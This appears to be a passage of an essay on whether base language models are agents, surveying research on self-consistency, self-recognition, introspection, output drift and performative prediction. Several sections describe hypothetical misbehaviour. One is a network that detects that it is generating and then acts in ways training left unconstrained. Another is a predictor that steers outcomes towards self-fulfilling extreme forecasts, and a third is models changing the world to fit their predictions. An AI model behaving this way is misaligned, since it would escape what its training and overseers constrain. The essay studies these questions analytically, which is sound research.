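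But the effect vanished when Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. If the model treated any answer as evidence, it should have given that one some weight too. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model has a drive to be consistent with itself. It may instead be predicting how a single speaker behaves, since people usually repeat an answer they have just given.

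In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues found something closer to predictor-policy incoherence. At each turn, a model looked up a number in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, even when it had more than 200 billion weights. To an onlooker, a page of wrong sums suggests a careless writer who will make more mistakes, but the model's ability to add had not changed. Models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not show the effect.

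Studies of slot-machine choices give mixed evidence of the delusion. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that a model with 2 billion weights tended to repeat the most frequent choice in its context even when it paid badly, much like the imitator stuck on machine 3. A version with 27 billion weights largely avoided this, but favoured whichever machine had paid best so far and explored too little. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026), larger commercial models almost always began with the first of two equally good machines and tended to stay with it, while people divided their choices about evenly. Because early wins made the models more likely to stay, their persistence is weaker evidence of the delusion than repeating a choice that keeps losing.

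### An onlooker whose words have effects

During generation, a base model's outputs determine what happens next, but the model predicts their consequences as an onlooker would. To choose "buy" in order to make a profit, a system needs P(profit | do(buy)), the probability of a profit if it intervenes to buy. The trader's records supply P(profit | buy), the probability of a profit given that the trader was observed buying. This difference supports the step from premise 2 to the conclusion, because training on fixed text can fail to teach the effects of intervening, which are useful for acting.

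It does not prove that a base model never acts. A man who picks a horse by tossing a coin and then feels certain that it will win has still placed a bet. People can misjudge their own actions in this way and still be agents. The trader model differs from the man because it does not use its forecast of profit to choose. It buys half the time because the expert did, and would do so even if it expected every purchase to lose money.

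The models that Douglas and colleagues conditioned on winning are harder to dismiss, because a desired result does affect which move they make. In the three-cards game, such a model wins two games in three after learning only from random players, who win three in eight. When nothing relevant is hidden, observing a move and choosing it give the same probabilities, so a model can learn from fixed records which moves lead to a win. This counts against the view that training on fixed text can never produce behaviour suited to a goal, though whoever writes the first token still has to supply the goal.

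### Could a model infer that it is the author?

A defender of base models may object that the context often shows who is writing. The internet contains many descriptions of language models and their mistakes. If a model could infer that it had written the text in its context, it could give that text less weight as evidence.

In principle, this would work without any special machinery. Suppose the context states that the writer was guessing. A guesser is equally likely to write "Maxwell" whoever the real author is, so P(a | s) is the same for every s and has no effect on the result. Reading the name as evidence then gives the same answer as treating it as an intervention. If g is the probability that the writer was guessing, the earlier numbers give

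P(Maxwell is the author | the text names Maxwell) = 0.95 × (1 − g) + 0.05 × g

This is 0.95 when g is 0 and 0.14 when g is 0.9. A model could therefore be free of the delusion to any degree, depending on the probability it assigns to the writer being uninformed.

For this to happen in ordinary generation, the model would have to identify its own words. The sampling program has a record of which tokens it drew, but it adds them to the context as if a user had typed them. Ortega and colleagues compare the record the model lacks to the copy of each movement command that the brain sends to its sensory system, which may explain why people cannot tickle themselves. They suggest using different symbols for a token the model generated and the same token from another source. Even with only two tokens, this would increase the number of possible three-token contexts from 8 to 64. The model would have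 to learn what follows from both kinds of symbol, but text by other people contains only the kind for tokens the model didn't generate.

Without such a mark, the model would have to recognise its own writing from the text alone. Classical pretraining does not reward learning this, and Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found essentially no difference between how a base model processed its own text and other models' text. Better imitation may make the task harder, because the more a model's guesses sound like an expert's statements, the harder it is to tell that they are guesses.

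The model would also need to distinguish names it had learned from names picked by chance, perhaps by checking how probable the name was before the draw. Otherwise, even if it identified "Maxwell" as its own output, it could treat a random choice as one it had a good reason to make.

*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) shows that systems trained only on records can learn how to use actions to discover causes, especially when the records include explanations. The paper also notes that hidden common causes remain a problem for such learners, and it leaves open how well the results carry over to less simplified settings.

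Even a complete solution would correct only the model's expectations. A trader model that treated its trades as random draws would put the chance of profit at 0.5 after both "buy" and "sell". It would still buy half the time, because that is how often the expert bought.

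## What changes when outputs are fed back as inputs

The trader model keeps the expert's habits because generation leaves its weights unchanged. Premise 4 generalizes this into the claim that running a network won't give it an aim if training didn't. But generation requires a sampler and a loop as well as the trained network. The sampler is the code that draws a token from the network's probabilities, and the loop is the code that appends the token to the context and runs the network again.

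### The network, the sampler and the loop

Sloan (2026), in *Where is it like to be a language model?*, presents a short text-generating program in which only one line calls the network. Because the rest is ordinary code, Sloan identifies the model with a single run of the network, which takes a context and returns a list of probabilities. On this view, the model only predicts, and the program around it picks each token.

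In the ferry example, the random number was 0.67, which fell in the range for "island". If an engineer changes the number to 0.30, the token becomes "dock". The same happens if the engineer leaves the number alone but makes the network give "dock" a probability of 0.70. So the token depends on both the network and the sampler. The loop has no effect on that token, but without it the token would not be included in the network's next input.

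How much the sampler settles varies from token to token. A common measure is the entropy of the list of probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over all the tokens. If one token is certain, the entropy is zero. The ferry list has an entropy of 1.49 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which makes it about as open as a choice between four or five equally likely tokens. Asvin G. and Lindsey measured entropy in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an assistant with 70 billion weights. The median was 1.74 nats on web text but only 0.02 on the assistant's own chat answers. A choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.02 when one of them has a probability of about 0.997, so at most positions in those answers the draw had almost nothing left to settle.

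A network can thus leave the sampler almost no choice by giving one token nearly all the probability. Pretraining discourages this wherever the text is hard to predict, because overconfidence raises the loss. Post-training need not discourage it, and Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that a model writing its own answers may benefit from less random sampling. The view that token selection happens outside the model is therefore more convincing for base models than for assistants.

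Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Shattering the Agent-Environment Interface for Fine-Tuning Inclusive Language Models*, draw the boundary differently. They describe generation in the terms of reinforcement learning, with the text so far as the state s, the network as the policy and the sampled token as the action a. Appending the token then gives the next state with no further element of chance:

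sₕ₊₁ = T(sₕ, aₕ)

Many policies in reinforcement learning are random, and researchers still count the moves they produce as the system's own. Xu and colleagues point out that in the language case, oddly, the agent also simulates its own environment, since continuing the text requires nothing from outside. This description works well for their purpose, which is designing a training method. But the description would fit a network with random weights equally well, so it can't show that a base model acts.

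Another view is that the running loop may be an agent even though the network alone is not. Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, calls the network "Static GPT" and the system that repeatedly samples from it "Dynamic GPT", and considers agency more likely in Dynamic GPT. The network performs a fixed number of calculation steps for each token. The loop can run for much longer and keep intermediate results in the text it has written, so in practice it can carry out almost any calculation. Nardo adds that simple rules can produce very complex systems, so someone who fully understood the network might still not understand the loop.

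Calculating more is not the same as acting, though. Butlin's objection still applies, because connecting outputs to inputs gives the network an opportunity it never learned to use. Sloan's objection that the loop is ordinary code is weaker. A heater is also an ordinary device, but a thermostat can regulate a room only when connected to one.

Sloan also considers a comparison with honey bees. We can learn little about how bees live from a single bee, because evolution refined the swarm as a unit, and perhaps we can learn equally little from a single run of the network. Sloan replies that one run is useful on its own, since people would gladly consult a model that could answer with only one token. A better reply for base models is that pretraining never refined the sequences they generate, so they have no counterpart to the swarm. This reply doesn't apply to assistants whose developers rewarded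 them for whole answers.

If the loop is the candidate for agency, premise 4 does not quite apply, because a programmer designed the loop and nobody trained it. Design can organise a thing, as it does a thermostat, so the loop may be organised in a way that did not come from training. But the programmer only wanted the text to continue, and did not specify anything the text should bring about.

### Good predictors that generate badly

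A defender of premise 4 could reply that everything specific in the output still comes from the network, and that training did fix the network's behaviour. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives two counterexamples in *Two problems with ‘Simulators’ as a frame*.

In one example, someone adds a token to a model's vocabulary that means "I am generating" and never occurs in the training text. Until this token appears, the model gives it a probability of 1% at every position and scales down the probabilities of all other tokens so that the total stays at 100%. Once it has appeared, the model gives it a probability of 100% at every later position.

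On the training text, every true token now has 0.99 times its former probability, so the loss rises by −log 0.99, or about 0.01 per token. That is small next to the drop of 0.23 between GPT-3.5 and OpenAI's recent model. In generation, the chance that the token has not yet appeared after n draws is 0.99ⁿ. By the 69th draw, half of all outputs contain it. For an output of 1,000 tokens, the chance that it appears somewhere is

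1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.99996

Almost every long output therefore contains something that does not appear in the training text. After the token first appears, the model could repeat it forever or do anything else without changing the loss, because no passage in the training text reaches that point.

Ordinary training would be unlikely to leave 1% probability on one such token, since every step lowers the score of a token that does not appear. Removing the same 1% is much harder when it is spread over thousands of rare tokens, each of which is correct in some contexts but wrong in this one.

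Greenblatt's other example does not raise the loss at all. It uses a cryptographic hash, a code that a computer can easily calculate from a text but cannot feasibly turn back into the text. In this example, every passage in the file consists of 30 tokens of hash followed by the 30 random tokens that the hash encodes.

1. The network cannot predict the hash, because it encodes random tokens that come later. The best it can do is give every token the same probability.
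2. It cannot predict the next 30 tokens either, because that would require reversing the hash.
3. After 60 tokens, it can calculate the hash of the second half and compare it with the first. In the file, the two always match.
4. In generation, the sampler draws the two halves independently, so they practically never match. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance is one in 10¹⁵⁰.

The network can therefore detect with near certainty that it is generating, and training has not constrained what it does next. A program could easily write valid passages by choosing the second half first and then calculating its hash, but a next-token predictor has to write the hash first. If it gave extra probability to the hash of a text it had already chosen, its loss would rise on a file full of other hashes.

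A perfect predictor would avoid both problems. It would give the unseen token a probability of zero and reverse the hash to continue with the right text, but no actual model can do this.

The examples refute a strict reading of premise 4. Training limits what a network does with text like the training file, but generation can lead to contexts nothing like it. A network that steered only during generation would need to recognise generated text, which it could do from a hash that doesn't match. Still, behaviour that training leaves open need not be directed towards anything, and a network could just as well produce nonsense after the mismatch.

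### Drift away from the training text

In practice, models move away from their training text as they generate. If a model matched its source, the average entropy of its next-token probabilities would stay about level over a long passage, as it does for human writing. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that this entropy rose in GPT-2 and an older kind of network. It also proved that a small average error in prediction allows a much larger error in generation, which can grow with the square root of the passage's length. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) likewise concludes that, in the worst case, a low loss does little to constrain what a model generates.

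Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, repeated the measurement on base models from four families, ranging from about half a billion to 70 billion weights. Each model read the first 128 tokens of a Wikipedia passage, a short story or a solution to a programming problem, and then wrote up to 1,024 more. Across 5,000 examples of each kind, the loss on the human continuations stayed level or fell slightly, while the entropy of the models' own continuations kept rising.

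Larger models were not much better. The trends that Cao and colleagues fitted imply that a model ten times as large has a gap only about 11% smaller on prose, though about half as large on code. They explain this with a simplified model in which generation goes off course whenever it produces a token that appeared only once in training. The chance of that at each step falls with the number of training tokens m roughly as

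m^(1/α − 1)

where α is larger when rare tokens make up less of the text. For prose α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to zero and more data hardly helps. For code α is about 1.5, which gives an exponent of −1/3. In this account, rare tokens do the work of Greenblatt's "I am generating" token, although nobody put them there on purpose.

The direction of the drift depends on the sampling temperature. When Asvin G. and Lindsey had the base version of Llama continue web text, the entropy fell as the text grew at low temperatures and rose at a high temperature. At a temperature of 1 it stayed about level. This seems to contradict Cao and colleagues, but the level result comes from only 20 continuations.

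To find out why, Asvin G. and Lindsey appended single tokens to a fixed context and measured how the entropy changed from H to a new value H′. If S is the surprise of the appended token, minus the logarithm of its probability, the results roughly fit

(H′ − H) / H = a × (S − H) / H + β

with a positive a. So a token that is less surprising than expected makes the next list more certain, and a more surprising one makes it less certain. In the base model β was near zero, which means that a token exactly as surprising as expected left the entropy about the same. In the assistant's chat format β was strongly negative, and the entropy fell even then.

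At a low temperature, the sampler keeps choosing unsurprising tokens, each of which makes the network's next predictions more certain, and the text may end up repeating itself. At a high temperature, the sampler more often chooses surprising tokens, which make the predictions less certain, and the text becomes incoherent. The same weights can produce either result depending on the temperature the operator sets, so training alone does not determine what the running system does. This is a reason to treat the loop as a system with properties of its own, but not to call it an agent, since neither kind of drift serves an aim.

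### Do base models notice that they are generating?

A run of the network may be able to detect that it is inside a loop, although Sloan writes that it cannot. The loop doesn't label the tokens it appends, but drift may leave signs in the text, and the network can also compare each token with the probability it gave that token one position earlier. For text sampled at a temperature of 1, average surprise equals average entropy. The two can differ in text from other sources, which might reveal the source. But this would help a base model little, because pretraining also pushes the two averages together on human text.

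According to *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, larger models "often become aware" that they are generating text, because what they generate drifts away from the training text. The post cites its author's experience as evidence but gives no examples. In the comments, one sceptic doubted that a model would say it was a language model unless a prompt steered it that way. Another commenter reported the same experience as the author with a large model, but was not allowed to share its outputs. They expected the same result in an experiment where completions were selected at random rather than picked by a person for being striking. Sceptics asked for a reproducible demonstration in base models, and one objected that pretraining penalises any claim to be a language model unless the training text contains such claims.

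The training text includes examples of machine-written text. Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* describes how GPT-3 sometimes repeated a sentence many times and then added, "This is an example of text produced by a transformer language model". Repetitive text of this kind on the internet often came from discussions of GPT-2, so the remark was a good prediction of what would come next. A reader who knew those discussions could have made the same guess. A model can therefore recognise that a page looks machine-written without recognising that it wrote the page.

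Controlled tests have mostly supported the sceptics. Ackerman and Panickssery (2024), in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, found that Llama3-8b-Instruct could reliably distinguish its own writing from people's, but its base model could not. Asvin G. and Lindsey likewise found no difference between own and other text in a base model. *Me, Myself, and AI*, a 2024 test of what models know about themselves, reports that all 16 models it examined, including base models, beat chance. But its score combines recognising one's own text with several other abilities, so it is weak evidence about this one. None of these experiments tested the situation the original claim describes, in which a large base model runs for thousands of tokens and its text drifts.

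### Assistants reading their own text

The evidence is stronger for assistants. Asvin G. and Lindsey had five assistants answer the same 20 questions and then read one another's answers. Each had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other assistant's. In a wider comparison across model sizes, this difference was absent in models with about 2 billion weights and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion.

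*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (G., June 2026), a follow-up, asked Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct directly whether it had written a text. The model wrote one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles in each of 22 characters, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. It then judged the summaries 23 times, once in each character and once as the ordinary assistant.

As the ordinary assistant, the model gave "Me" a probability of 0.85 to 0.88 for summaries it had written in its ordinary voice, and close to zero for summaries by people. It was about as confident that it had written the base model's summaries, though it had not. The probability was 0.89 for the librarian's summaries but 0.05 for the pirate's, even though the same weights had produced both. The test therefore measures whether a text sounds like the assistant, not whether this network generated it.

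Entropy explained much of the pattern. For each character, G. compared the assistant's entropy on the character's text with the model's entropy when it read the same text in character. The larger this gap, the less often the assistant said it had written the text, with a correlation of −0.81. When a distinctive character was judging, the best predictor was usually how much easier the text was to predict for that character than for the ordinary assistant. G. suggests that the model compares "I wrote this" with "the assistant wrote this", but did not find the mechanism. Low entropy alone cannot explain the results, because famous passages by Shakespeare were also easy for the assistant to predict, and it correctly said that it had not written them.

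Such results may not hold for all assistants. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models to identify their own text and found that they rarely did better than chance. Only four models ever named themselves as the author, and most guesses named a GPT or Claude model.

### Words placed in a model's mouth

A model could also judge whether it wrote a text by comparing the text with what it was about to say. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) reports experiments from 2025 that tested whether Anthropic's Claude assistants do this.

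1. The model reads a sentence and has to say what word comes to mind.
2. The experimenter fills in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer.
3. The experimenter asks whether the model meant to say that or whether it was an accident.
4. In some trials, the experimenter also adds the pattern of internal activity for "bread" while the network processes the original sentence.

Without step 4, the models typically called the word an accident. With it, Claude Opus 4.1 did so significantly less often across 50 pairs of sentences and words, and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of bread. Adding the pattern only after the forced word did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depends on what the network was computing before the word appeared, not just on how odd the word looks.

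Asvin G. and Lindsey found something similar in Llama. After the assistant had freely answered a request such as "Think of a food", they replaced its stored calculations for the request with those for a question about haggis. The assistant then wrongly reported that someone else had written the start of its answer. This happened at some point in the answer for all eight topics they tried. When both models were given the same open request 50 times, the assistant varied its choice of topic much less than the base model did, so it had a more definite plan to compare with the text.

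One source of auto-suggestive delusions is that the model has no record of its own outputs. This comparison partly makes up for that. But it checks the text against the network's predictions, and the sampler can draw a word to which the network gave a low probability. The model would then presumably classify that word as not its own.

Base models have done badly in a related test, in which the experimenter injects a pattern for some concept into the model and asks whether it detects an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. None of the base models Lindsey tried did better than chance. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the base version of Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion weights claimed to detect a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection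 and 42.3% of trials without one, so its answers did not indicate whether a thought had been injected.

Even in assistants, the ability may be modest. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models detect only that something is unusual and then make up what it is, and that their most common wrong guess is "apple". But a poor score may partly reflect the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) raised a Qwen model's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% by having it read a document arguing that such introspection is possible, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A better prompt might likewise reveal some ability in base models that the usual prompt misses.

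Researchers can see when these abilities appear in OLMo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the model at each stage of training. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested entropy on the 32-billion-weight model, and *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested the detection of injected concepts on its successor, OLMo 3.1.

| Stage | Lower entropy on own text | Detection of injected concepts |
|---|---|---|
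| Base model | No | No, with many false alarms |
| After training on example conversations | Only in the assistant's turns | No: false alarms exceed hits by 11.5 points |
| After training on pairs of better and worse answers | Yes, in every format | Yes: hits exceed false alarms by 9.8 points |

The answers used in both later stages existed before the training began, so, as in pretraining, the model's outputs did not affect its training data. This is a problem for the argument against base models, which assumes that such training cannot organise a system around its own outputs. Asvin G. and Lindsey also found the result surprising. They suggest that training on the assistant's turns makes the model more certain there, so its own text becomes less surprising and the entropy falls further. In that case the lower entropy would be a side effect of confidence. Detecting injected concepts seems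 to need more than fixed text, because training on only the better answers left the model with more false alarms than hits, while training that compared them with worse answers did not.

Neither ability amounts to choosing words for their effect on what comes later. A model could recognise every word it had generated and still produce each one as a forecast. Acting doesn't require such recognition either, since a novelist may not recognise a page she wrote twenty years ago.

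## When a prediction makes itself true

A forecaster's job is to report whatever the evidence supports, which seems to leave nothing to choose unless the forecast helps bring about what it predicts. Then several different forecasts might each turn out accurate if somebody made them. A base model generating text is an extreme case, because the program draws each token using the model's own probabilities.

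### Forecasts that change the odds

Suppose a ferry company announces every week the probability q that Saturday's ferry will sell out. People who hear a high number hurry to book, so the announcement changes the chance that it describes. Let f(q) be the true probability of a sell-out after the company has announced q, and suppose, with invented numbers, that

f(q) = 0.1 + 0.8q

If the company announces 0.9, the true probability is 0.82, so the announcement is too high. If it announces 0.2, the true probability is 0.26, so the announcement is too low. An accurate announcement must be a fixed point of f, which is a value q that satisfies q = f(q). Solving this gives 0.2q = 0.1, or q = 0.5.

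*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such forecasts performative. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), the word comes from the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", does something by being said. In an example from the 2020 paper, a bank predicts that a customer is likely to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

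The ferry company can find the fixed point without knowing f. If it announces 0.9 for long enough, it will see 82% of ferries sell out. It can then announce 0.82, see 75.6% sell out, announce 0.756, and so on. Each round removes a fifth of the remaining distance to 0.5. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeatedly retraining a model on the outcomes it has influenced converges in this way if the outcomes respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function has a suitable shape. If the slope of f were above 1, the distance from the fixed point would grow each round.

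Sometimes there is no accurate forecast to find. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) describes a hypothetical man called Bob who, whenever a machine tells him whether he will probably do something, does the opposite. The machine predicts Bob with 99% accuracy as long as he doesn't see the prediction, but it cannot show him an accurate one.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible, because publishing a forecast can defeat it. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, used fixed-point theorems to prove that accurate public forecasts can exist. If f(q) is the outcome after forecast q is published, and people's response has no sudden jumps, then f(q) = q for at least one forecast, which is therefore accurate.

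Perdomo shows that a forecaster who randomises can match the outcomes on average even with jumps, but that the forecasts may be worthless. In one example, an event becomes 0.01 more likely than announced if the announcement is 0.5 or lower, and 0.01 less likely if it is higher, so no single announcement is accurate. A forecaster who picks at random between 0.5 and a number barely above it will be right on average and pass any test that doesn't treat those two numbers very differently. The average squared error is about 0.25, the same as announcing 0.5 for a fair coin toss. Always announcing 0, or always announcing 1, would reduce it to 0.01.

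Someone who saw only this forecaster's record might conclude that the forecasts were excellent and had no influence. As with the ferry and the train in the training file, the only way to find out whether the forecast affects the outcome is to change the forecast and see whether the outcome changes.

### Accuracy and a good score

A forecaster whose announcements affect the outcome can often get a better score by being wrong. Below are the results if the ferry company scores its announcements with the pretraining loss.

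| Announced q | True probability f(q) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

The only accurate announcement has the worst score of the four. Announcing 0.04 makes a sell-out unlikely, and unlikely events are easier to forecast than events with even chances. Announcing 0.96 scores equally well because it makes a sell-out likely. With squared error, 0.5 would be the worst possible announcement.

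*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that this problem is typical. Even with scores that reward honesty whenever forecasts have no influence, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point for a broad class of randomly chosen responses to the forecast (setting aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1). A specially designed score can bring the best forecast as close to a fixed point as one likes when there are two outcomes, but no score can guarantee this when there are three or more, as there are for a language model, which forecasts among tens of thousands of tokens.

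Which way a learner moves depends on whether its updates take its own influence into account. The ferry company's weekly corrections treated last month's sell-outs as given and moved q towards them, in the direction of f(q) − q, so q stopped at the fixed point. An update that also accounted for the effect of q on the number of sell-outs would move q towards 0.04 or 0.96. Ordinary gradient descent on recorded outcomes treats those outcomes as given, as the company's corrections did.

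A response can also have several fixed points. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, readers decide whether to withdraw their money after a newspaper publishes the probability of a bank run. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. An editor who cared only about accuracy would have no reason to prefer one over another, although the bank would prefer 10%. But the average pretraining loss would be lower for 10% and 90% (0.33 for each) than for 60% (0.67).

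### When every forecast is accurate

Generation takes this to the limit. If the model gives "dock" a probability of 0.40 and the program samples at a temperature of 1, "dock" appears in 40% of runs. If the weights had been different and had given "dock" 0.90, it would have appeared in 90%. For the next token, therefore,

f(q) = q

and every value of q is a fixed point. The same is true of whole passages. The model can still be wrong about anything outside the text. Writing that the ferry has left does not move a ferry.

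So during generation, accuracy gives the model no reason to write one thing rather than another. The equation holds only at a temperature of 1, however. With two candidate tokens and a temperature of 0.5,

f(q) = q² / (q² + (1 − q)²)

and a token with a probability of 0.60 appears in 69% of runs. Only 0, 0.5 and 1 are then accurate. An operator who lowers the temperature thus makes most of the model's probabilities wrong as forecasts of its own text.

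A loss computed on the model's own samples would favour some accurate forecasts over others. At a temperature of 1, the average loss is the entropy of the model's probabilities, which is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens, 0.33 for a split of 0.9 and 0.1, and zero for a certain token. A model that always writes the same text, perhaps one word over and over, would therefore get the best possible score. This is a special case of a result by Oesterheld and colleagues, who prove that when a response has many fixed points, such scores favour the most extreme ones.

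Hubinger and colleagues worry about a predictor that takes into account its own effect on the world. Even if it optimized only the accuracy of its current prediction, it would score better by choosing a fixed point at which the outcome is almost certain. But pretraining on fixed text does not reward this choice, and training on the model's own samples would not automatically reward it either. If the updates treat those samples as given, they follow f(q) − q, which is zero everywhere in this case, so the average update is zero.

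A base model gives "dock" a probability of 0.40 rather than 0.90 because of the training file, where that probability was a forecast with a right answer. A person who could make any of several forecasts true would need some other reason to pick one, and the philosophy of intention is largely about such reasons.

### The shopper and the detective

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagined a man who goes round a shop with a list, followed by a detective who writes down everything the man puts in his basket. The two lists may end up identical, but they differ in how a mismatch with the basket is corrected. As the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the detective changes his list. If the shopper has picked up margarine when his list says butter, he has to change what is in the basket. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit.

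A base model in training is in the detective's position. When its probabilities disagree with the training text, gradient descent changes the model's weights, not the text. During generation, the probabilities resemble the shopper's list because they determine what text is produced. But the sampler draws each token directly from them, so no mismatch arises unless something intervenes, and without a mismatch we can't tell whether the probabilities or the text would be corrected.

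Suppose the program has drawn "dock" and the model's next probabilities favour a sentence about tying up. An engineer could then create a mismatch by replacing "dock" with "island". A model that acted like the shopper would try to get back to the dock, perhaps by writing "island, or rather the dock". A base model will usually continue with the island, because most documents that mention an island do. It would write the correction only if it predicted that the writer would make one. By this test, a base model generating text is still like the detective, even though somebody else uses the detective's notes to fill the basket.

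The test's result is less clear for assistants, which tend to have a definite topic planned before they write. When Asvin G. and Lindsey started the Llama assistant's answer on a different topic, the entropy of what followed rose. This might be like the hesitation of a shopper who finds margarine in his basket, but it doesn't show that the assistant was trying to return to its own topic.

*Prediction and Decision*, a 2026 draft, distinguishes predicting what you will do from deciding what to do. Suppose you are about to play a game and want to know whether you will lose. You can predict the outcome from evidence such as your past results, or you can decide to lose, perhaps to please a child. Either way, you form a view about whether you will lose. But pleasing the child is a reason to lose, while your poor record is only evidence that you will. Other people can also predict whether you will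 lose, but they can't decide for you whether to lose.

A base model's probabilities are estimates of what comes next in text like this, which anyone could try to predict. If the context mentions that a captain fears storms, the model can use the fear as evidence that the captain will stay in port. The fear may be the captain's reason for staying, but the model uses it only to predict what comes next.

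### Intentions as self-fulfilling beliefs

The American philosopher David Velleman holds that an intention is a belief, and that "I will take the nine o'clock ferry" expresses a belief that causes the person to take it. On this view, as Holton points out in the lecture notes *Free Will XV*, someone who has not yet decided can correctly affirm either "I will take the ferry" or "I will stay at home", because whichever she affirms will come true. The two statements contradict each other, but the evidence doesn't require her to affirm either. Velleman thought this helps to explain why people feel free when they decide.

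Her position closely resembles f(q) = q, so a base model has the kind of freedom Velleman describes, at least in the sense that many different probabilities would all be accurate. But Velleman requires more of an intention. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, his full definition of an intention is an expectation that makes itself true, that the person has because she wants it to come true, and that represents itself as this kind of expectation.

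The same notes explain the second condition with an insomniac whose belief that he will not fall asleep keeps him awake. The belief makes itself true, but he doesn't intend to stay awake, since he would much rather sleep. The belief came from worry, and no wish to stay awake supports it.

A base model is more like the insomniac than the ferry passenger. Once there is a sampler, the model's probability for "dock" makes itself true, but the model assigns that probability because of how often the word occurred in similar text, and would assign the same one if "dock" led to something terrible. The third condition also fails if the model does not represent the fact that its outputs determine the next token. Pretraining does not reward such a representation, and the self-recognition experiments found little sign of one in base models.

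Michael Bratman disputes Velleman's theory. According to the MIT notes, he objects that people can intend to do something without believing they will succeed. For example, someone can intend to stop at a bookshop on the way home while knowing they may forget. If Bratman is right, a state of mind does not become an intention by making itself true, and we can infer even less from f(q) = q about whether a model acts.

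### Deliberation and prediction

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn argued that someone who is still deciding what to do cannot, or should not, assign probabilities to her own options. The slogan for this thesis is "deliberation crowds out prediction."

One argument for it starts from a view that goes back to Frank Ramsey, that a person's degree of belief is the price at which she would bet. Suppose Maria is deciding whether to take the ferry, and a bookmaker sells a ticket that pays £100 if she does. If she has no strong objection to going, she can buy the ticket for £30 or £90, take the ferry and make a profit either way. The price she accepts therefore doesn't show how likely she thought she was to go.

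Alan Hájek replied in 2016 that people can predict a choice while deliberating about it, and that the argument reveals a fault in the bet. Offering Maria £100 changes what she will do, just as a warm thermometer changes the temperature of a thimbleful of water, but the water still had a temperature beforehand. People also seem to make predictions like this all the time. A man deciding whether to have another drink may expect, from past evenings, that he will.

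In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, Liu and Price (2019) argue that much of the disagreement is about words. The thesis is true if a degree of belief is defined as a readiness to bet, but false if that definition is extended slightly. They find that James Joyce, a decision theorist who rejects the thesis, agrees with its supporters on the underlying facts but uses words like "intention", "prediction" and "belief" differently.

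A base model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If these probabilities are the model's beliefs about its own next output, and Levi and Spohn are right, then the model is not deliberating about which token to write. If Hájek is right, the probabilities are not evidence against deliberation, but they are not evidence for it either, because a weather forecast also contains probabilities.

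Suppose somebody offers the bet to the model, in a context which states that the writer will receive £100 if the next word is "dock". Maria would treat such an offer as a reason to act. As with the harbour master's log, a base model would presumably raise the probability of "dock" only as far as it predicted that such a writer would take the money.

Post-training may change this relation between predicting and deciding. Asvin G. and Lindsey describe the change as a move from simulation towards "enaction", in which a model treats its own internal states as determining what it will write. Assistants have firmer plans and lower entropy in their predictions than base models do. This fits the description, since people who have made up their minds also stop seeing their options as equally likely. But certainty alone doesn't indicate a decision, because a base model is also nearly certain of the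 next word of a famous poem.

### Acting to make predictions come true

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, treats acting as a form of prediction, because moving is one way to reduce prediction error. On this theory, a person who reaches for a glass first predicts the feeling of the glass in her hand, and her muscles then move her hand until what she feels matches the prediction.

*Predictive Minds*, by Jan Kulveit, Clem von Stengel and Roman Leventov, concludes that the language models of 2023 fit the theory except that they lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the results. They had a model of their inputs, and training reduced its errors. Their outputs also affected the world, for example when a user carried out a plan a model had written, so Kulveit and colleagues call each token in a conversation a micro-action. But information about these effects came back mainly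 in the text used to train their successors, about once a year.

Kulveit and colleagues expected developers to tighten the loop for commercial reasons, and models to become more aware of themselves as a result. They thought models might also learn to change the world to fit their predictions, without anyone intending it. To illustrate the growth in self-awareness, they imagined someone who sees the world only through dozens of security cameras. She could find herself on the screens by learning her hair colour, but waving a hand would work much better.

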